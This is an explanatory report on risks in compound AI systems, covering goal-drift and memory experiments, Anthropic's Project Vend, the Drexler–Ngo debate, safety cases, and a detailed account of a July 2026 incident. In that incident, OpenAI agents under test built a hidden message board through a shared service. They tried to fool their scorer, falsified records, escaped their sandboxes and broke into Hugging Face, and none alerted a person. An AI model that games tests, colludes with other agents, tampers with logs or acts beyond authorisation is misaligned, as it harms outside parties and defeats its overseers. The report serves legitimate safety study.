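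Firmer wording wasn't enough when the model first had to pursue profit to build up the fund and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the wrong ones. All the models were worse at undoing earlier choices than at making new ones. A coding system with the same weakness might follow a new security policy in the code it writes next but leave the old code unchanged.

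Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the original goal just as far back in the text, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. A model that copied these strings would be unable to trade. The more random strings the researchers included, the further the models drifted. This suggests that imitation of earlier replies matters more than distance from the original goal, but the evidence is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

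Newer models resist the pressure but can still continue a drift that another model began. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they worked alone, the newer models held to their goal for all 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and received the full history of that run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the versions of the test.

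Several of the others recognised the right goal but only partly returned to it. They put new money into the right shares but kept the old holdings. Models that more reliably obeyed the operator's instructions over a user's contradictory ones weren't consistently better at resisting drift. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they ordered the queue in an emergency room. Inherited drift is therefore a real weakness, but its size in one simulation is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

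A builder might start a job on a cheap model and pass it to a better one when it gets difficult. Passing on the full history gives the second model the first one's habits. Passing on a summary avoids some of that, but summaries lose facts and rules. A worker that starts afresh with a short task and a complete list of rules avoids both problems, which is a reason to use bounded tasks. The orchestrator usually can't start afresh, because it has to keep track of the whole job.

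Drift can also lead toward safety. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout. In one case, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated check of users' logins, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. The later tasks weren't simply harder, because the researchers shuffled the tasks between runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift.

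The operator had decided not to put security first, but the model gradually stopped complying. We may be glad that it preferred security, but anyone able to write comments in the code could use this preference to steer it. Grok Code Fast 1 even drifted from privacy towards usefulness, exporting users' records without anonymising them.

### Memories of what worked

Unlike compaction, which shortens the history of one task, a memory carries lessons from one task to the next. The shop's orchestrator keeps one in its file of notes. Several research groups have asked how learning this way affects safety when the model itself doesn't change.

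In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. The table shows how many of these requests the agents carried out on a web-browsing test. For the last column, they removed the memory and lengthened the instructions by the same amount.

| Model | Before | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
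|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories made the agents less safe, since extra text of the same length had little effect. The memories described how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents even less safe. Adding memories of refusals helped, but it also led the agents to refuse harmless requests. *MemEvoBench* (2026) similarly reports that removing accumulated memory led to far fewer unsafe answers.

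A memory can also give a system a new aim. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent stored its past actions and the customers' ratings. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its safety score had fallen sharply. From then on, an observer would have predicted its behaviour better from the goal "get high ratings" than from its instructed goal, "serve customers within the company's rules".

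In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 such memories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. One showed a medical assistant that reassurance earns good feedback, and the assistant then advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models often repeated whatever had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the company, but none did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules only reduced the average rate of this behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

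Tidying up a system's memory is also risky. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which software merged old entries and kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. At the shop, "the owner approved this refund because the parcel was lost" might become "the owner approves refunds". In the tests, the lost limits led to unauthorised actions, which stopped when each memory was stored with a label recording how much authority its source had.

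In a compound system, all the components may read the same memory. A shortcut that one component discovers can then spread to the others, including the reviewer meant to check it.

### Systems that rewrite their own tools and structure

Some agents also write tools and save them for later. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and was designed to get the agent to build a tool, such as one that unpacks compressed files. The second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, where the file might contain a trap. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool was faulty from the start, and sometimes it was sound but the agent skipped a check that the new setting required.

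The experiment most relevant to compound systems changed how the components were arranged. An automatic search tried different workflows for writing code and kept those that solved more problems. The best workflow was quite ordinary: the model wrote three answers independently, and a further step picked one. When the researchers gave this workflow requests for harmful code, it refused only 5.6% of them, compared with 36.3% for a single answer from the same model.

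The selecting step caused much of the drop in refusals because it favored detailed solutions. If one of the three answers contained working malicious code and another only a harmless imitation, it tended to choose the malicious code. Nobody had asked for a less cautious system, and the model's parameters stayed the same. The search scored workflows only on how well they solved coding problems, so it did not penalize them for losing refusals. Instructing the selecting step to pay attention to safety raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

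### Outputs that come back as inputs

A system can also change its surroundings and then respond to the change. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues showed that a language model that kept revising its social media posts to get more engagement also made them more toxic. Each round of reactions shaped the next round of posts. Later work has extended this to agents with lasting memories, as in the refund experiment, and to groups of agents.

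In a group, the loop can turn a mistake into an accepted fact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent produces something false, a second treats it as real, and others adapt to the second. Suppose a worker at the shop wrongly notes that the bank has approved a new payment format. The orchestrator files the note, and another worker cites it in a report. The reviewer now finds two documents that agree, though both come from the same mistake. Each component has reasoned sensibly from the information it had. Tests of how easily agents adopt a wrong answer don't show whether the group would give it up after a correction.

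Customers can also be part of the loop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases in which something went wrong between people and agents. In 56 of them, the agent drifted from its role or from what its user wanted. In one of these, a Claude model ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give away goods, until it set prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke.

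### A manager for the shopkeeper

An obvious remedy is to put a second model in charge of the first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of this in a small, real shop in the company's office. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran the shop and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it a manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or rejected financial decisions. Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model.

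| Concession to customers | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Free items | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager reduced the concessions that Anthropic had been worried about, but other concessions took their place. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects that this may have happened despite the manager. Anthropic traces many of the shop's problems to the models' training to be helpful, which the manager had also received.

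On some nights, the pair also formed a feedback loop, exchanging increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" as each responded to the other's enthusiasm. Neither had any reason to end the conversation. Anthropic eventually stopped these exchanges with firmer instructions.

Making Claudius follow a procedure helped more. It had to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. A third model that made only T-shirts and other branded goods also did well, in part because its job was clearly separate. These lessons are plausible, but they don't come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic upgraded the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and the staff grew tired of asking for discounts.

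The results are what one would expect when a checker shares the blind spots of the model it checks. A manager with the same leanings as its subordinate can enforce a specific rule, such as a ban on selling at a loss, but is a poor defence against a general tendency to please. When a customer proposed a contract for onions at a fixed future price, both models responded enthusiastically, and neither recognised that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

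### From one version to the next

Over months, changes to a system can add up even if each of them passes a test. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a simple calculation. If each new version complies with safety rules 1% less than the one before, nobody is likely to notice the difference. After 50 versions, the share of the original compliance that remains is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

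The system has then lost about 40%. Real changes are less regular, and some will be improvements, but the calculation shows why the shop should compare each new version with the first as well as the previous one.

Shao and colleagues found that models that trained themselves on tasks they had invented gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

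Competition could produce a larger change. If a single agent does a job better or more cheaply than a team with separate roles and human approval, companies have a reason to remove the separations. They might then abandon decomposition even if it works well as a safeguard.

### Why tools might turn into agents

A tool AI only calculates or advises, and a person decides whether to act. An agent AI acts on its own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would be less intelligent as well as less useful than agents, because learning itself involves choosing actions. A system that can decide which data to collect, what to look up and how long to think will learn more than one that has to work with whatever it receives. Branwen was responding to some people's hope of getting the benefits of very capable AI safely by building only tools.

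Language models complicate this argument because they acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting at all. But companies then trained these models to use tools, producing the coding agents that businesses can now buy. At least for software work, AI development has moved in the direction Branwen predicted.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) applied similar reasoning to Drexler's proposal. He agreed that narrow services might replace people in most jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought the proposal faced a trade-off, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

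His main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that between an understanding service and a writing service. He accepted that an advanced system might have parts, but he doubted that people could specify what each part does, or even understand it, without making the system much worse. Training a system as a whole had already beaten designs with hand-made parts on simpler tasks. He pointed out that if we drop the requirement that each part has a known job, we could call every lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

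Ngo also expected the parts to merge because they need the same abilities. If a legal service and a planning service both have to understand people, building that understanding once is more efficient. He also worried about the orchestrator, the component that combines the others. An orchestrator that can handle any task needs broad knowledge and long-range plans, so it is the hardest part to keep bounded.

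Ngo's last objection is that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, or on another system's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep her involved. It might then connect the systems and give them an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others.

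### Drexler's answers

In his report, Drexler accepts that training a system as a whole is powerful, but questions what this would mean for a system that does everything. Holding a witty conversation and driving a car have different inputs and different measures of success, so there is no single result to train for.

He adds that a part often learns better outside the task that needs it. A car trained only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball into its path, but a system that had learned about playgrounds would often have seen children chasing balls. A component with wide experience of how people behave could therefore help with driving, conversation and many other tasks. On this view, training improves the components without merging them.

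Drexler separates fast tactical decisions from slow strategic ones. He expects people to hand missile defence and high-speed trading over to AI systems, because anyone who hesitates loses. Strategic decisions allow more time. A system good enough to make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one by instinct. People therefore lose little by keeping the choice, and giving it up is risky. Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

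### What recent systems suggest

Events have favoured Ngo's view on shared abilities. Anthropic ran its shop on general-purpose models without training one for shopkeeping, and the same model served as both manager and shopkeeper. The playground example also turned out differently from how Drexler seems to have imagined it. Developers benefited from wide experience by putting it all into one large model, which they then use for almost everything.

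Builders still divide work among an orchestrator, workers and reviewers, which pass each other text that people can read. Some of this is habit, but separate roles also bring practical benefits, as with the model that made T-shirts. The merger has happened inside the components, which preserves Drexler's structure but weakens some of the safety he expected from it, because parts with the same training share tendencies and mistakes.

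Evidence on whether people keep strategic control is mixed. In Project Vend, Anthropic withheld the means of payment, so Claudius always had to ask a person before buying. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, has since given agents more control. Fortune (2026) describes its later businesses, in each of which a lead agent acts as chief executive over sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customers. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs presents this arrangement as having no human "decision-makers", although the company formally employs the staff at its San Francisco store and guarantees their pay.

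Andon Labs runs these businesses to find out what happens, so they show that a company can remove people from such decisions, but not that competition forces it to. A firm that gave up control because its rivals had done so would be better evidence against Drexler.

Drexler's argument also assumes that someone decides whether to transfer control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a more gradual route, in which a user grants a permission for one purpose and the agent goes on using it for others. The user never extends the permission, and nobody revokes it. Executives may well refuse to hand over their strategy and still lose much of their control over it this way, particularly if they approve most requests without reading them closely. Drexler's reasons for expecting people to keep their authority don't rule out this drift in who decides.

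### Training the parts together

Joint training would more directly test Ngo's claim that learned interfaces beat designed ones. Suppose the shop's supplier trained the orchestrator and workers together, rewarding all of them whenever a release succeeded. The team might become much more efficient. But each worker would then learn to do whatever made the release succeed, including writing handoffs that influence the orchestrator. Its task would still be short, but its reward would depend on results well beyond that task. MONA is designed to remove this incentive.

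The handoffs between models might also come to carry hidden meanings, as the rewritten applications did in MONA's loan experiment. Two models trained together could presumably develop hidden signals faster than one trained alone, and neither the reviewer nor the owner would have taken part in the training that gave those signals their meaning.

So far, the experiments have trained or optimised only part of the system. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an outside supervisor that monitors agents and corrects them when they drift. This is joint training only in the limited sense that the supervisor learns detection and correction together. The workflow search in *Your Agent May Misevolve* changed the system's arrangement but not the model, and even that removed most of the system's refusals. None of the drift experiments trained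 an orchestrator and its workers together, so they don't show whether doing so would produce a better team or, in effect, a single agent.

A builder could look for signs that jointly trained workers have merged by replacing one with an equally capable model from outside the team. If the replacement can do the job from the written handoffs, the roles are still separate in a useful sense. If the team fails until the replacement has trained with it, the handoffs probably carry information that an overseer can't read either.

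## What did the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents separately when they found a way to communicate, organised themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to do any of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking another organisation without authorisation.

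Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

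### Many agents, each working alone

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The instructions ruled out any other method. The tasks were narrow and had fixed budgets, though some budgets allowed several days of work.

Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But the sandboxes all installed software through one internal service that didn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of each other and leave messages. The online shop would have the same weakness if its workers couldn't contact each other directly but all saved their files in one shared folder.

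Agents had already used the service this way during training. In May, an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing, and more notes followed. In early July, heavy agent traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI's repairs incidentally erased the messages. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July repairs didn't realise how significant it was. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

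The tests also had very little oversight. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning in many of its other projects weren't running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because the company has since studied this kind of behaviour.

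### From a request for help to a common project

Many of the tasks had no solution by the permitted method. ExploitGym's creators put the share at roughly 30–40%. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Comparing them with the other 700 gives

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

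The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent left a request for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour of the first request, one agent suggested a way to work out the hidden codes without attacking the software, and another later confirmed that it worked. Submitting those codes would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had obtained them. But agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this, so they spent the following days trying to fool the check they expected.

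This turned the agents' separate problems into a shared one, because a trick that worked on the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, whatever its software. The agents mainly tried replacing the software with easier versions, falsifying the records of their own actions, and interfering with the scorer.

About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The new agent became the main coordinator of this work and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

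The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources, asked each other to pause, and vetoed plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules often worked, but agents sometimes ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and then went ahead.

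### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could help only the other agents. For example, to learn how the scorer behaved, an agent had to submit its answer, which ended its run, so anything it discovered would reach the board after it had stopped. Other experiments were likely to leave the agent unable to complete its own task.

The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little of their budget left. They also pressured agents that had already seen their shortcut code, because these agents expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. After others urged it to, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

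Calling the behaviour "sacrifice" makes it sound more selfless than it often was. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer backed out of a riskier version when its own turn came, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed what the others would learn. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that the agents' altruism "was not absolute" and that they were more willing to take a loss when the benefit to others was large.

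Still, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and several ended their runs early in these experiments. This gave the group information that no single agent could have obtained, because an agent can't study what happens after its own run ends.

### Joining the attack

The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to attack Hugging Face, where they thought private data might include records of earlier test runs. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack.

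Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained internal credentials and some private data. Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

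The 90% figure shows how readily agents joined in once they were part of the group, but not how an average agent would have behaved. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and most never found the board. Those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample.

Wijk and colleagues used a model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one reason.

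| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

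The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined without a direct order and gave more weight to their own tests than to helping the group.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no authority to attack an outside company. When a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and resumed.

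A few agents refused to take part. Others kept to some limits and ignored larger ones. During the break-in, one agent asked the board whether it could politely email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was no user to tell, although by then they had access to the internet. If 1,200 independent agents had each had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that none would do so is

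0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. Either the chance for each agent was far below 1%, or the agents were so alike that their decisions were hardly independent.

As in the simulated consultancy, refusals did not expose the misconduct. The agents that refused left the board, and the design gave no agent the job of reporting misconduct or a reason to do so.

### Why did so many agents cooperate?

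Part of the answer is that each agent was already trying to pass its test. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and OpenAI found that cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some of that cheating earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of it. So the agents started with much the same aim without anybody having to persuade them.

The impossible tasks help explain why the agents went so far. An agent that could solve its task by the permitted method had less reason to look for another. The main model's training had also encouraged persistence, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the board. Cotra thinks the evidence better supports explaining the behavior by the tasks' impossibility than by their subject. She cites an agent with an impossible biology task that also broke out of its sandbox, although nobody had asked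 it to hack anything.

Neither of these explains why the agents helped each other. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents through an approved tool. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in rare cases improvised their own channel during training, and training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents that rebuilt the board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed.

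About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on that one research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Copies of a model with similar instructions and problems tend to reason alike, just as checkers with correlated errors tend to miss the same faults. Cotra's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the group was more like one person than a crowd. The investigators noticed that agents often understood each other's very terse messages immediately, which would fit this explanation.

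But the 95% doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to join than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it launched, so nobody outside the company can compare how often each kind joined. The explanations also overlap, because the same model was persistent, had practice collaborating and supplied most of the agents. Researchers would have to rerun the test with solvable tasks, or with a mixture of models, to separate them.

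### A new collective goal or a shared one?

OpenAI had started each agent separately, with no top-level agent, and the coordinator had only as much authority as the other agents gave it. Before the reports came out, people tended to assume that one agent had been in charge. For example, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the question of whether there had been "value drift" between a top-level agent and its subagents.

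A group can get an aim from its members, from an orchestrator or from the way it combines their work. The coordinator clearly shaped this group's activity, but it can't have been the source of the aim, because agents were trying to cheat the scorer before the coordinator arrived. It also wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and it seems to have disengaged when the attack revealed nothing about the software it was trying to replace.

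The evidence fits a shared aim much better. Nearly all the agents whose reasons the investigators classified wanted something that would help them pass, and attacking the scorer served that purpose for all of them. We don't need to assume that the group, though large, had any aim beyond those of its members.

The agents' aim did widen, though, in a form of drift that took days rather than months. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident, and found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked to gain access and information for the group. An agent that started out trying to pass its own test might end up trying to help all the agents on the board pass.

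Sharing a board also let the agents pursue longer and more ambitious plans than any one of them could have carried out. The board preserved projects after the agents that began them had stopped, and it spread the mistaken belief about the scorer to agents that had never read the paper. When one approach failed, other agents tried another. The group was goal-directed by the plain definition, because assuming that it aimed to fool the scorer predicts much of what it did.

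The incident is therefore strong evidence that the agents acted together, but weak evidence that the group had a goal that no member had. To establish such a goal, researchers would need to find the group working towards an outcome even when it helped no member pass its test. The agents that gave up their own runs come closest, but they were helping others pass the same kind of test, and many thought they had already failed theirs.

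The agents' language doesn't show whether the group had a goal of its own either. They called themselves a "collective" and wrote about sacrifice, but language models learn such words from human writing. Patel's critics accused him of treating the agents too much like people. Cotra replied that their motives are in many ways alien, but that it makes sense to speak of goals when agents study the scorer, form theories about it and prepare backup plans. Her argument supports calling the agents goal-directed, but it doesn't show whether the group also had a goal.

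### What the investigators could not establish

The independent investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It left out most of the earlier activity in training, as well as the following week, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. What we know about training therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

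The investigators also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could study what the agents had done and written, but they couldn't change the conditions to find out which ones affected the agents' behavior.

The investigators' understanding of the incident depended heavily on the data they received. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set was much more complete, and they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in it. Cotra says that until then they didn't know whether the talk of holds and vetoes reflected real coordination or was "weird play-acting".

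At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to tamper with their records. The false entries the investigators found were small and obvious. The investigators couldn't rule out more skilful tampering, which would have been harder to find.

No team could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been acting deceptively.

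Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model they used as an analyst had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. It might have understated the agents' deception if it favoured them, or exaggerated how well they worked together if it was easily impressed. The basic facts are more certain than the account of the agents' motives, because Hugging Face and OpenAI found evidence of the break-in separately. The claim that agents knew they were out of bounds is also supported by quotations that people can read, though the systematic check for it covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

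OpenAI could remove confidential material from the investigators' report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote directly. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

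### How alarming was it?

Cotra considers the agents' motives "significantly closer to AI takeover" than anything researchers had seen six months earlier. Cheating then typically involved one agent altering a test within minutes or hours. The agents in the July incident worked for days on projects that might have taken weeks, gathered access and tools in case they proved useful, and accepted losses to help each other. She worries that a model assigned to investigate or monitor such a group might side with the group.

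The strongest point on the other side is that the agents had a limited aim. They were trying to pass a test, and they directed nearly all their deception at an automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. Astral Codex Ten quoted one view that the incident was a textbook case of AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. That seems accurate, but Hugging Face still suffered a real break-in, and the methods the agents developed could have served a worse aim.

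Some early commentators suspected that the incident was a publicity stunt. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may have been right to criticise how the company presented the incident. It is harder to believe that OpenAI staged it, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked its own agents to it.

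Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, cites Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because it runs so much untrusted code. The agents might therefore have been less successful against other companies.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, great persistence and misleading messages from other agents happened to coincide. That exact combination may well be rare, but its elements are not, since agents had been improvising message boards in training since May, and workers often receive tasks that they can't complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

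A commenter on *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI could have prevented the incident at modest cost by running the tests on machines with no outside connection, and blamed the company's culture. This criticism is fair for a hacking test, but the same precaution is harder to apply to the compound systems that companies sell, because agents that write software or run a business usually need shared tools and internet access.

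## How can the remaining risk be measured and lowered?

To measure the risk left in a compound system, an engineer first has to decide what the system includes. OpenAI's agents, for example, interacted through a software service that testers would have treated as background if they had tested any single agent. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, companies set out what the system includes in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

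A safety case for the online shop's coding system might start from the claim that no customer can see another customer's orders. The builder would divide this into smaller claims, such as that every route to the records checks who is logged in, and give evidence for each. Critics can then challenge individual steps in the argument. Unresolved doubts show where the residual risk lies.

### A safety case that tested one component

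In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind concluded from its tests that it did not have both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They found that DeepMind had largely treated the system as a base model with people overseeing it. They describe a realistic deployment as having 11 parts, including an orchestrator, a memory, tools, access rules, monitors and logs, but DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

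The other parts of a system can supply what the model lacks. Its instructions and memory may contain facts about its surroundings that it could not have worked out. An orchestrator can chain file reads and configuration changes that each look harmless. A model that fails a test of stealth may therefore still be part of a system that does harm unnoticed.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything, but the code had access to the market and the ordinary controls failed.

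DeepMind listed weaknesses in its own argument but did not estimate how much risk those weaknesses left, so Barrett and colleagues concluded that the overall residual risk was unknown. They judged the argument by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the argument for such a decision or meant it as research. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

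### Risk ratings in words

Anthropic rates the risk that remains after its safeguards in words rather than numbers. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low rather than very low". Anthropic says it did so because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

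The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Several are about the models and others are about the safeguards around them, such as monitoring, code review and sandboxes, so Anthropic covers more of the deployed system than DeepMind did. The claims are hard to combine because they give likelihoods in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive faults in its aims that nobody knows about, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did. One reader might take these to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.2% chance that such faults exist and the safeguards fail. Another might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance, ten times as high.

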